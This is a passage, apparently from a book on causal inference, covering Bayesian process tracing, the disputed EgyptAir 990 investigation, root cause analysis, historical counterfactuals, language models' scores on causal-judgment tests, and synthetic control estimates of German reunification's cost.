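In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) gave guidelines for putting numbers on qualitative evidence but cautioned that the probabilities "cannot be unambiguously specified". In their earlier working paper, *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, they more bluntly conceded "a substantial dose of arbitrariness" and doubted that formal analysis would remain manageable beyond illustrative examples. They still consider explicit analysis important for training people's intuition and showing scholars exactly where they disagree.

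Suppose a colleague thinks the convoy's checkpoint clerk is careless and writes down a badly wrong time on one trip in five. The 0.05 becomes 0.20, the final odds become 2.4 to 1, and the probability of snow rises from 37.5% to 71%. The conclusion therefore depends on a guess about the clerk, but the director and the colleague now know that this is what they disagree about, and they can settle it by comparing the clerk's other entries with fuel receipts.

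In *Bayesian Answers*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2023) reduce the guesswork by deriving the probabilities from a model of how the cause works. Their example is an authoritarian government that collapsed after an economic crisis. The theory is that a crisis brings governments down by leaving them unable to pay their supporters, so the clue is a drop in those payments. With their simplest figures applied to this example, 50 of every 100 governments that suffer a crisis cut the payments. All 50 fall, although 25 would have fallen anyway. The other 50 keep paying, and 25 of them fall for unrelated reasons. Altogether 75 fall, and 25 of them would have survived without the crisis.

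Before anyone looks at the payments, the chance that the crisis brought down a particular fallen government is one third. Tian and Pearl's formula for the probability of necessity gives the same figure. If the investigators find that payments dropped, the chance rises to 25 out of 50, or one half. If payments continued, it falls to zero. Finding that payments dropped is therefore only passing a hoop test here, because a government can cut its payments in a crisis when it would have fallen anyway for other reasons.

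The figures in a model like this can come from earlier cases or experiments, if the new case resembles them. Investigators also can't adjust one number without changing others. For example, if crises led to cuts 80% of the time, the starting probability would rise from 33% to 44%, and finding a cut would raise it only to 50%.

The chapter also considers which clue to look for first. Suppose one clue has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 under the two explanations, and another has probabilities of 0.099 and 0.001. Finding either would multiply the odds in favor of the first explanation by 99. But if the explanations start at even odds, searching for the more common clue would be expected to remove over nine tenths of the uncertainty, measured as variance. Searching for the rare clue would be expected to remove only about 5%, because the search will nearly always fail. An agency with one day to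 investigate should therefore read the checkpoint logs before looking for a signed confession.

### Which rivals make the list

Van Evera's tests compare an explanation being true with its being false, and it could be false in many different ways. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to specify the alternatives. Humphreys and Jacobs reply that this isn't logically necessary. A murder court can ask how likely the accused's fingerprints would be on the door if the accused were innocent, without listing everyone else who might be guilty. Humphreys and Jacobs grant that thinking about other suspects may help the court estimate that probability. The director's 0.50 for the checkpoint was such an estimate, since it averaged over stops before and after the checkpoint.

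The simple version of the method also does not allow for more than one explanation being true. Zaks (2020) argued in *Updating Bayesian(s)* that Bayesian process tracing had a gap between principle and practice. In Zaks's view, its advocates gave researchers no clear and comprehensive instructions for carrying out their recommendations and did not acknowledge how unnoticed mistakes affect the conclusions.

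Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2022), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, answered that Bayes' rule always holds because it is a rearrangement of a basic law of probability. When causes can combine, the researcher should rewrite them as mutually exclusive explanations. With two murder suspects, Adam and Bertrand, the explanations might be that Adam acted alone, that Bertrand acted alone, or that Bertrand lured the victim to the place where Adam struck.

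Another possibility in the convoy case is that snow held up the convoy and the drivers also made an unplanned stop. The plough crew's entry would then have a probability of 0.30, as with snow alone, and the late time at the checkpoint a probability of 0.50, as with a stop alone.

| Explanation | Plough log | Late at checkpoint | Product | Probability, starting from equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
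| Snow only | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 8% |
| Unplanned stop only | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 79% |

The combination explains both clues, which had seemed to contradict each other. Even if the director had given it only a 10% chance at the start and split the rest equally between the other two explanations, it would now be the most likely of the three at 45%. Bennett and colleagues are right that the mathematics can handle overlapping causes, but it can only handle the ones somebody has thought of. A director who never considered the combination would have calculated 37.5% correctly and been misled by the result.

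### How an air-safety board finds a probable cause

Air-crash investigators practise process tracing with unusually good clues. A flight data recorder stores the positions of the controls many times a minute, a cockpit voice recorder stores the sounds, and the wreckage often shows what broke. Even so, two official teams can reach opposite conclusions from the same recordings, as they did over EgyptAir flight 990.

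A Boeing 767 left New York for Cairo on 31 October 1999 and crashed into the Atlantic off Nantucket, killing all 217 people on board. Because it crashed in international waters, Egypt was responsible for the investigation as the country where the aircraft was registered. Egypt delegated the investigation to the US National Transportation Safety Board and sent a team to take part.

The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) reconstructs the flight's last minutes. The captain went to the toilet, leaving a relief first officer at the controls. A little over a minute later the autopilot disconnected, and eight seconds after that the throttles moved to idle. Within a second or so the elevators, the hinged panels on the tail that tilt the nose up or down, moved to push the nose down. The relief first officer quietly repeated "I rely on God" before and during the dive. The captain came back asking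 what was happening. The elevators began to move back up, then split, with the left going up and the right down. Somebody shut off the engines, and the captain called "pull with me" several times before the recorders lost power.

The competing explanations were, broadly, a mechanical failure and the actions of a pilot. The investigators considered possible failures in the elevator system and ruled out those whose effects were too far from the recording. Four remained, each requiring two things to go wrong at once. The investigators then used ground tests, calculations and a simulator to work out what each of the four would have done to the aircraft.

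Three of the four failures would have driven the failed elevator to about 6° nose-down, but the recorder showed about 3.6°. The figures would match only if the aerodynamic forces on the elevator were about 79% greater than the investigators had assumed, which they considered extremely unlikely. One version of the remaining failure, a jammed and broken control cable, matched the recording for a few seconds and then diverged. Pilots who flew these failures in the simulator were consistently able to recover. The board ruled out mechanical failure and concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but it did not determine why he made them.

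The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* rejected this. It said that a double jam in the hydraulic actuators that move the right elevator was consistent with all the recorded information. It did not name a single cause, but called a mechanical defect "plausible and likely".

| Clue | American reading | Egyptian reading |
|---|---|---|
| Elevators first moved about 3.6° | A double jam would have driven one of them to about 6° | Boeing's predictions were unreliable, and ground tests often contradicted them |
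| Sheared pin and misplaced spring in a right-elevator actuator | There was enough clearance that the spring could not have caused a jam | The damage came before the impact and fits a jam |
| Sheared rivets in the elevator linkages | The impact or the salvage probably sheared them | They sheared in opposite directions, so one impact cannot explain them |
| Elevators split, left up and right down | The two pilots were working against each other | Shock waves near the speed of sound, or the loss of the right elevator, could explain it |
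| "I rely on God" | A pilot surprised by a failure would have called out or asked for help | Egyptians say this in everyday life, and never before an evil deed |

The two sides mostly agree that these clues exist, but they disagree about how likely each clue would be under the other side's explanation. Fairfield and Charman expect explicit probabilities to reveal this kind of disagreement. The sheared pin is close to a smoking gun for a jam if impacts rarely shear such pins, but it is almost no evidence for one if they often do.

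Some of the disputes look easier to settle than others. The Egyptian investigators were right that nobody had validated data on the 767's elevators above Mach 0.91, and the aircraft reached about 0.99. This weakens the American account of the split. But the objection doesn't apply to the first movement of the elevators, which happened at a lower speed, where certification flights had checked the figures. The Egyptian investigators' own summary of the ground tests also weakens their case. In those tests, a double failure sent the right elevator to the limit of its travel, and it stopped responding to the control columns. But on the recording, both elevators moved back together after the captain returned, and the right one briefly passed neutral into nose-up before it reversed.

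The movement of the throttles is also hard to explain by a jam. The Egyptian report suggests that the crew pulled the throttles back to slow the aircraft in the dive, but the board found that they began to move about a second before the elevators did. Because that gap is so short and the recorder sampled different controls at slightly different moments, this is weaker evidence than the angle of the elevators.

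The Egyptian team argued against a deliberate act, stressing that nobody had found a motive and that a psychiatrist had found no sign of depression or psychosis in the relief first officer. Those points affect the starting odds that he crashed the plane on purpose. Airline pilots very rarely do so, though it is also rare for two actuators to jam together. The board's probable cause covers his control inputs but not his intent.

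The teams also began with different lists of possible causes. According to Learmount's *Pilot suicide or mechanical failure?*, a report for the magazine *Flight International*, the Egyptians proposed 18 possible failures, but only the four that the Americans had chosen were tested in the simulator. The Egyptians did not rule out that the pilot was avoiding another aircraft, because radar showed unidentified returns nearby. They could not check this because the US authorities withheld some of the radar data as classified. They also complained that the board had settled on suicide within two days of recovering the recorders, based on a bad translation.

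Both sides had a stake in the findings. Boeing supplied many of the predictions about its own aircraft, and the Egyptian authority oversaw the airline. Their dispute was still useful, because Egyptian pressure over the sheared rivets led the US aviation regulator to order inspections of the elevator linkages on other 767s in 2000 and 2001. That was a sound precaution whether or not the rivets had anything to do with flight 990.

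### Finding what the model says to look for

Flight 990 is famous for the disagreement among its investigators, so it is poor evidence of how often investigators agree. It does show that they can disagree even after a long inquiry with excellent recordings. Nobody can repeat the flight to see who was right, though engineers can sometimes repeat an AI agent's run.

Investigators can also agree merely because they share the same assumptions. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel summed this up as "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Investigation manuals typically sort causes into people, technology, organisation and information, on the assumption that these combine in a more or less linear way to produce an accident. An investigator who follows such a manual will find causes of those types, and the organisation will then fix them. Following the manual therefore determines the rival explanations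 before anyone has looked at the case. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that even a major accident may not overturn a mistaken theory of safety, because people explain the accident afterwards in a way that fits the theory.

The most discouraging evidence comes from hospitals, which began borrowing *root cause analysis* from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in the late 1990s. After a serious incident, a team reconstructs what happened, identifies underlying causes and recommends changes. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) point out that the name covers a range of approaches and tools. They question the quality of many analyses and warn that political interests can hijack them. They also find that the analyses tend to lead to weak safety measures and that the results often don't reach the people who need them.

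A hospital team may have a few weeks, little training and no authority over the staffing levels or equipment purchases that contributed to the harm. These limits are part of why the team may be tempted to stop at a cause that everyone can accept and the hospital can act on, such as a nurse who skipped a check, and then recommend retraining the nurse.

The term "root cause" can also mislead. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from the US government's patient-safety agency, explains that several errors and flaws often have to coincide before a patient is harmed. Singling out one can hide how they combine, and some specialists would prefer the name "systems analysis". The primer also reports that root cause analysis is among the most widely used methods for improving patient safety, but that little data supports its effectiveness and hospitals have no agreed way to follow up on the results.

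The popular "5 whys" technique has the same gap. Card (2016) notes in *The problem with '5 whys'* that the World Health Organization and the English National Health Service both promote it, and that its popularity does not rest on any evidence that it works. The investigator asks why the incident happened, then asks why about each answer until they have asked five times. For the late convoy, the five answers might be that the trucks got stuck, they had no chains, the depot had run out, nobody had reordered, and the post was vacant.

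At no step did anyone list a rival answer or look for a clue that would tell the two apart, though each answer sounds reasonable and the last one suggests something to do. If the investigator is 80% sure of each of the five links, and the links are independent, the chance that the whole chain is right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An early mistake also makes the later answers useless. If the checkpoint log shows that the convoy was already hours late before it reached the snow, filling the vacant post at the depot will not make the next convoy punctual.

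## Judging what would have happened otherwise

Evidence from within a case can show that snow delayed the convoy, but not when the same trucks would have arrived by the valley road, because that trip never took place. Any answer has to rest on argument, and scholars of history and politics have disagreed for more than a century about how to do this and whether to do it at all.

### Removing one fact in thought

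Early in the twentieth century, the German historian Eduard Meyer wrote that Hannibal, Frederick the Great and Bismarck had each brought about a war by a decision they could have made differently. Meyer thought it was pointless to ask whether the wars would have happened anyway, since nobody could answer. The sociologist Max Weber replied that historians have to ask. Saying that Bismarck's decision mattered for the war of 1866 means that events would have gone differently without it. Meyer himself had reasoned this way about two shots that set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848. He thought it didn't matter who fired them, because any accident would have started the fighting.

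Weber's method rests on *objective possibility*, an idea that criminal lawyers were already using to decide whether someone's act had caused an injury. The historian imagines that one fact was absent or different, then uses general experience to judge what could be expected to follow. Weber applied this to the battle of Marathon, where the Greeks defeated a Persian invasion in 490 BC. He judged that if the Greeks had lost, a Persian empire that ruled through religion would probably have stifled Greek culture. Historians can base this judgment on what they know about how Persia treated the regions it conquered and about the condition of Greece at the time. Because a defeat would probably have led to a different course of events, Weber counted the victory as an "adequate" cause of the culture that followed.

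In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, Fearon (1991) argued that a researcher with one case and one suspected cause has too few cases for any statistical test and must add more. The only two options are to find real cases that resemble the first but lack the suspected cause, or to imagine the same case without it. Political scientists often do the second in their case studies without saying so. Fearon's main recommendation was to state the imagined case openly so that others can challenge it.

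Fearon's chief example is the First World War. Stephen Van Evera, who named the tests used in process tracing, blamed the war partly on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among Europe's leaders that striking first would bring a great advantage. To support this, he described a 1914 in which the same leaders understood how strong defence had become. He argued that they would have felt less pressure to mobilise first, armies could have manned their own trenches without crossing frontiers, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed local. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, objected that the powers had chosen offensive plans to protect their allies. He argued that with purely defensive armies, their threats on an ally's behalf might not have been credible, which could have made smaller wars more likely.

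Neither of them can test their version of 1914, but their disagreement has narrowed to whether defensive armies can deter attacks on allies, and there is evidence on that from other periods. Ranking causes is harder. To show that the cult of the offensive mattered more than the alliances, for example, a historian has to imagine one 1914 with the alliances but no cult and another with the cult but no alliances, and argue that war would have been less likely in the first.

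### The historians who refuse

Many historians reject counterfactuals. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, summarises E. H. Carr's complaint that they are "parlour games" in which writers choose a turning point arbitrarily, speculate about what came next, and tend to arrive at whatever suits their politics. Richard Evans criticised them as wishful thinking at book length in *Altered Pasts* (2013). He also wrote that counterfactuals "aren't any real use at all" for understanding why the First World War happened, a claim that The Counterfactual History Review's *Really?* (2014) quotes and disputes.

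On the standard view, nearly every causal claim about a single event contains a counterfactual. Carr himself called the study of history a study of causes, and a historian who says that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the war implies that without it war would have been less likely, at least that summer. Levy notes an exception for claims that something was *sufficient* for an outcome. For example, "Any convoy that meets a metre of snow will be late" implies nothing about convoys that meet none. Another complication is Anscombe's case of pre-emption, in which something else would have produced the same effect.

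In *The Possibilities of History*, Nolan agrees with Evans that long, detailed alternative histories are marginal to good historical work, but argues that historians constantly rely on more modest ones. For example, anyone who asks why a general war broke out in 1914 and not in 1911, when France and Germany came into conflict over Morocco, has to consider how one might have broken out in 1911.

Counterfactuals do not favour great men over impersonal forces either. Frank Harvey's study of the Iraq war, for example, concluded that Al Gore would probably have invaded too if he had won the American presidency in 2000. Still, Levy admits that writers who stress chance and writers who stress structure often reach opposite conclusions about the same event, as Carr predicted. The standard answer shows that historians cannot avoid asking what would have happened, but not that they can answer the question.

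### Rules for changing the past

In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for telling good counterfactuals from convenient ones. The last column of the table applies them to the convoy.

| Criterion | What it demands | For the late convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what follows | The same trucks leave at the same hour by the valley. Are they still late? |
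| Cotenability | The supporting assumptions must fit the change and each other | If a storm warning keeps the convoy off the pass, it sends other traffic into the valley too |
| Historical consistency | Rewrite as few established facts as possible | Change the dispatcher's choice but not the weather or the trucks |
| Theoretical consistency | Keep to well-established theory | Heavy trucks still lose speed in mud |
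| Statistical consistency | Keep to well-established frequencies | One valley convoy in five is late |
| Projectability | The assumptions must yield predictions about other, real cases | If market days clog the valley road, other market-day trips should be slow |

Cotenability, the least obvious of these criteria, requires the imagined change to be consistent with the theories used to work out its consequences. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because engineers would have developed the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that any theory of invention that predicts the car fifty years early should also predict the railway. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, thinks this criterion asks too much if it means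 that our theories must also explain how the changed fact came about. Suppose that a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and has reached 4,000. It could not have reached 8,000 by then, but we know that if it had, there would be 16,000 an hour later. That seems right, but Elster's objection still holds, because Fogel's theory of invention would still apply without the railways and would predict that someone would soon invent them.

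The rule of changing as little as possible is easier to follow for some events than for others. The plot against Franz Ferdinand could easily have failed, and Levy judges that failure was the more likely result beforehand. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is harder to imagine under this rule, because whatever had made it democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the effect of democracy alone on the Cold War. Virmajoki argues that a far-fetched change can still point to a real cause, and treats the rule as practical advice, since we have few real cases to compare with a world very different from ours.

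Levy recommends imagining alternatives to real events in moderate detail. Some detail is needed because, as Levy observes, it matters how Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives. Austria would have reacted differently to a shot that missed him and killed his wife than to no attempt at all. But every added detail makes the imagined story less probable.

Levy also asks whether a similar outcome would have happened later anyway. A Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often cited as a cause of the escalation in Vietnam. The presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another one always comes along. A director who concludes that a missing set of snow chains delayed the convoy should likewise ask whether some other shortage at the depot would have caused a delay in the next storm.

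### Experts and near misses

Rules like these assume that experts can weigh alternatives fairly. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how professional observers of world politics judge claims that a known outcome was a close call and could easily have been very different. Experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics, and who liked explanations to be settled, were more likely to reject such claims. For example, someone convinced that nuclear weapons reliably keep the peace has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in war.

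Some of that may be justified. If deterrence is reliable, then the crisis was safer than it looked, and an expert who knows this should say so. But the same crisis is among the best evidence on whether deterrence is reliable. Experts learn nothing from the episode if they use the theory to dismiss the near miss and then count the peaceful ending as evidence for it.

In an experiment on the Cuban missile crisis, experts judged how likely a peaceful ending had been on each day, and separately how likely more violent endings had been. Some first divided the violent endings into kinds, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean or spreading beyond it, and conventional or nuclear war. This "unpacking" raised the probabilities they gave to violence, so their probabilities for peaceful and violent endings added up to more than 100%.

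In an invented example, an expert gives peace an 80% chance and violence 20%. Asked about particular kinds of violence, the same expert gives 15% to a clash confined to the Caribbean, 10% to conventional fighting elsewhere and 7% to nuclear war. Each figure seems modest, but together they give violence 32%, which brings the total to 112%. The total doesn't show which answer is wrong. A detailed story can make an ending seem likelier than it is, but it can also remind the expert of possibilities that the word "violence" alone did not, much as listing "snow and a stop" rescued the director's inquiry into the convoy.

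Experts who ask only why things turned out as they did become too sure that the outcome had to happen, an error related to hindsight bias, while those who ask only how else things might have gone come to believe in too many alternatives. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both questions and then reconciling the answers. The simplest part of reconciling them is making the probabilities add up. Someone who lists five ways a product launch could have succeeded and estimates the chance of each should also estimate the chance that it would have failed anyway, and make the six figures total 100%.

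### How people pick out the cause

Most people who blame the snow have never heard of these rules. Psychologists have modeled how people make such judgments, and one model starts from frequencies. Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick proposed in 2005 that people first estimate a cause's *power*, the chance that it would produce the effect on its own, and then judge how likely it is that this power was at work in the case before them.

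Take the agency's records again, with 40% of convoys late over the mountain and 20% through the valley. Of every 100 convoys, other causes would delay 20 anywhere and spare 80. The mountain road makes 20 of those 80 late, so its power is 20/80, or 25%. If the road and the other causes work independently, the road is also strong enough to delay 5 of the 20 convoys that would have been late regardless. That makes 25 of the 40 late convoys on which the road's power was sufficient, and the chance that it caused this particular delay is

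0.25 / 0.40 = 62.5%

Under monotonicity, Tian and Pearl's probability of necessity for the same records was 50%. The two figures differ because of the 5 convoys with two sufficient causes. The probability of necessity excludes these convoys because they would have been late anyway, while Cheng and Novick's formula counts all 5 as made late by the road.

Simon Stephan and Michael Waldmann argued in 2018 that the answer should depend on which cause acted first. If slow loading had already made a truck six hours late before it reached the mountain, the road did not cause that delay. So the model must also include the chance that the rival cause acted before the road could.

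| How often the rival cause acts first | Convoys delayed by the road, of 40 late | Chance that the road was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 | 62.5% |
| Half the time | 22.5 | 56% |
| Always | 20 | 50% |

In later work with Ralf Mayrhofer, published in 2020, they tested this idea in four experiments that told people how strong each cause was, when it began and how long it took to work. People combined the three roughly as the model predicted. A timestamp can therefore show an investigator which of two sufficient causes was early enough, which more frequency records cannot do.

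Logicians deal with pre-emption differently. Suppose that snow held the convoy on the pass from one o'clock until seven, and that a strike closed a customs post further on during the same hours. Without the snow, the trucks would have waited six hours at customs, so the delay does not depend on the snow in the ordinary way. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, set out a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl under which the snow still counts as a cause. It allows the investigator to hold some actual facts fixed while removing the suspected cause. One such fact is that the strike never delayed these trucks. If that is held fixed and the snow is removed, the convoy arrives on time, so the snow is a cause. Removing the strike in the same way does not change the delay, so the strike is not a cause.

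Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues think people judge what would have happened otherwise by running the scene in their heads. In an experiment they published in 2017, people watched clips in which billiard ball A struck billiard ball B, which then went through a gate or missed it. One group judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it. Another judged whether B would have gone through if A had not been there, and a third judged only how the clip had ended. An eye tracker recorded where all the participants looked.

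People making causal judgements looked along the path that B would have taken without the collision. People who only had to judge the outcome did this much less. The surer people were that B would have ended up somewhere else without A, the more strongly they said that A had caused or prevented the result.

Gerstenberg and colleagues' *counterfactual simulation model* predicts how strongly people will call ball A the cause of what happens to ball B after they collide. A computer replays the scene many times without A, adding a little random error to B's movement to imitate people's uncertainty. The larger the share of replays that end differently, the more strongly people should call A the cause. In some of the clips, the two balls moved in exactly the same way and only a brick that B never touched was different. People gave A more credit for getting B through a gate when the brick would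 have blocked B's original path, so their judgments depended on more than the collision itself.

Judging what would have happened otherwise is about easiest with billiard balls, because everyone knows roughly how they move and the imagined replay lasts a second or two. In stories about people, other considerations also affect the judgment. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people more readily blame an unusual event than a normal one, an action than a failure to act, and someone who broke a rule or foresaw the harm. This may be another reason why hospital teams stop looking for causes when they reach the nurse who skipped a check, since the nurse broke a rule while short staffing was normal.

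### Language models as judges of single causes

Zhang and colleagues tested how often language models' causal judgements match people's. They used stories from psychology experiments and counted the majority's answer as correct. In one story, Janet forgets to oil a factory machine, which is her job. Kate, from another department, notices and knows how to oil it but does nothing, and the machine breaks down. Most people said Kate's inaction caused the breakdown. The test has 1,093 items, including extra questions and rewritten versions of the stories, and a model that always answered yes would score 53.8%.

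| Who answered | Asked directly | With a causal checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 67.2% |
| Four people, on 100 of the items | 65.8% | not tested |

The checklist makes the model record, for each event, whether it was necessary or sufficient, when it happened, and whether anyone broke a rule or acted knowingly. Fixed rules then turn most of those entries into a verdict. The gains are probably overstated, because Zhang and colleagues used the same rules to check the answers to the rewritten stories. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are also weak evidence about current ones.

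The human score also needs careful interpretation, because the answer key records a 51–49 split among the original participants as the same plain "yes" as a unanimous vote. A sensible person will therefore often be marked wrong. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) avoids this by adding the answer "ambiguous" for stories on which people split about evenly, and 45 of its 142 causal questions have that answer. It also reports that models infer stronger causal links than people do and sometimes miss the role of norms, such as our readiness to blame whoever broke a rule.

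Agreement with people is a doubtful target anyway. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases* (2026) compared models with people on probability questions about an effect with several possible causes. When the models reasoned step by step, the rank correlation between their judgements and people's was as high as 0.85. But most models were better at *explaining away*, which means lowering the probability of one cause after learning that another was present. For example, if a delivery is late and we learn that the truck broke down, snow becomes a less likely cause. Most models lowered their estimates much more than people did, as probability theory requires when either cause would be enough. Models also treated independent causes as independent, which people tended not to do. These questions were about how probable causes and effects are, not about which cause produced a particular outcome. Even so,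 an agency might well prefer a reviewer that disagrees with its staff in this way.

### When to believe the answer

Fearon later proposed, and Levy adopts, the rule that we should trust a counterfactual only where we understand the mechanism well and the stretch of time and space is too short for many mechanisms to interact. Fearon's example was cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a few fixed rules. The next few steps are easy to predict, but a small change at the start can produce a completely different grid later, even though these grids are far more orderly than societies.

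Al Gore would have won in 2000 with only a few more valid ballots in Florida, so imagining his victory requires a tiny change to the facts. Whether he would then have invaded Iraq depends on advisers, Congress, faulty intelligence and Saddam Hussein's responses over more than two years, so the answer relies much more on Harvey's argument. In Nolan's more extreme case, Abraham Lincoln survives the shooting in 1865. Lincoln would still have been president that June, but Nolan thinks there is no fact about who would have been president in 1990, because too many different histories are equally good continuations.

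The director's question about the valley road is more like the case of Lincoln's June. The question changes only one choice, the trip takes a day, and the agency knows how trucks behave on that road. Fuel receipts from other vehicles in the valley that morning would show whether the road was open and how fast traffic was moving. The receipts would not help the director show that a punctual convoy would have won the agency next year's contract, because that depends on rival bids, a new budget and officials who may not remember the delay.

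## Building the comparison that history did not supply

Fuel receipts from the valley help the director because other vehicles' trips can stand in for the one the convoy never made. Larger events rarely have such a close comparison. No other rich country absorbed a poorer one in 1990, as West Germany did, and a company launches a given product only once. Engineers can sometimes restart an AI agent from a saved state, which is impossible with a country. For events like these, researchers have blended several unaffected cases into an artificial comparison, studied episodes that nearly ended differently, and simulated alternative histories.

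### Blending unaffected cases

Suppose the relief agency broadcasts a one-off appeal for donations in its western region in March. In a typical month before the appeal, the west gave $60,000, the north $40,000 and the south $80,000, so the average of the north and south matches the west. In March the west gives $90,000. But a flood is in the news everywhere that month, and the north gives $50,000 and the south $90,000. Their average is now $70,000, so the appeal seems to have raised $20,000. A director who compared the west's March donations only with its earlier months would have credited the appeal with $30,000.

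Economists call this a *synthetic control*. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy. The unaffected cases form the *donor pool*, and the researcher has to decide how much weight each one gets. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, set out the calculation. Let X₁ₘ be the affected case's value on characteristic m before the event, and Xⱼₘ the value for donor j. The researcher picks the weights wⱼ that make this sum as small as possible:

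Σₘ vₘ (X₁ₘ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₘ)²

No weight may be negative, and together they must add up to 1. The numbers vₘ reflect how well each characteristic predicts the outcome. If Y is the outcome, the estimated effect at a later date t is the gap between the affected case and the blend:

Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

Abadie and colleagues used German reunification as their example. In 1990, income per head in West Germany was about three times that in East Germany, and many people feared that West Germans would pay heavily for the merger. To estimate the cost, they needed to approximate what West German income would have been without reunification. In their 2015 version, the donors were 16 other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They tried values of vₘ on data from the 1970s and kept those that best predicted West German income in the 1980s.

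The resulting blend was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. The other 11 countries got no weight. The *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* that Abadie and colleagues issued in 2025 gives the corrected figures for the years before reunification.

| Before reunification | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Austria alone | Average of the 16 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
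| Income per head | $15,809 | $15,802 | $14,817 | $15,038 |
| Trade, % of GDP | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 35.3 |
| Inflation, % | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Industry, % of output | 34.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.2 |
| Adults with secondary schooling, % | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 44.4 |
| Investment rate, % | 27.0 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 25.7 |

The blend is closer to West Germany than Austria is, and much closer than the average, except on inflation. West Germany had the lowest inflation in the sample, so no mix of the other countries' higher rates can match it. An ordinary regression also amounts to a weighted average of the donors, but its weights can be negative. Here it would have given Greece −0.09 and Portugal −0.08, and negative weights make it hard to judge whether the resulting comparison resembles West Germany. With the blend, a historian who knows Austria can at least argue about whether it deserves a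 weight of 42%.

West Germany's actual and synthetic incomes stayed close for about two years after reunification, which fits accounts of an early boom in demand, and then diverged. According to the published article, reunification reduced West German income by an average of about $1,600 per person per year through 2003, or 8% of the 1990 level. By 2003, income per person was about 12% higher in synthetic West Germany than in the real one. The corresponding figures in the 2011 draft, which included Canada among the donors and used slightly different weights, were $1,400, 7% and 11%.

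The estimate assumes that the blend would have kept tracking West Germany without reunification. Thirty years of close tracking is decent evidence for that, since countries that differed in some important unmeasured way would probably have drifted apart. A match over five years could easily be a coincidence. The estimate is also wrong if the event affects the donors. If northern listeners heard the relief agency's appeal and gave an extra $10,000, the blend would be $5,000 too high, and the appeal really raised $25,000. Reunification may similarly have helped or harmed Austria.

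### Testing the gap with events that never happened

A gap will always open eventually, so the researcher needs to know how large a gap would be surprising. Abadie and colleagues answered this with *placebo tests*, which apply the same calculation where there was no event. In one, they pretended that reunification had happened in 1975. A gap after that date would have shown that the blend predicts badly, but none opened. In the other, they pretended that each of the 16 donors in turn had reunified in 1990.

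Gaps for different countries are not directly comparable. Switzerland was the richest country in the sample for most of the period before 1990, so no mix of the others could match it, and its gap was already large in those years. Abadie and colleagues therefore divided each country's typical gap after 1990 by its typical gap before. West Germany's ratio was the largest of the 17.

The p-value is the share of countries, including West Germany, whose ratio is at least as large as West Germany's. With J donors, it can never be lower than 1/(J + 1). Here that minimum is 1/17, or 0.059, and the p-value would still have been 0.059 if reunification had halved West German incomes. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes at least 19 donors, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. The p-value is also hard to interpret, because it describes what would happen if the event struck a randomly chosen country,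 and West Germany was not chosen at random.

Some researchers get round the limit by leaving the affected case out of the count, which turns 1/17 into zero, but this produces too many false alarms. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, propose leaving out two cases at a time. The number of comparisons then grows roughly with the square of the number of cases, which allows much finer p-values. The guarantee is weaker, because it limits false alarms on average over many possible datasets but not for each one. For a Californian tobacco law, with 38 other states as possible donors, their p-value was 0.024, against 0.026 from the ordinary test. The result stayed significant until the lottery could raise or lower a state's chances by a factor of about 1.4 compared with an even draw. They conclude that it is robust under moderate confounding, meaning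 moderate differences in how likely each state was to get such a law. But a limit of 1.4 is hard to defend here, because Californians chose the law themselves.

Voters and legislators are not a lottery, and places that pass tobacco laws may already be the places where smoking is falling.

### How much the researcher can choose

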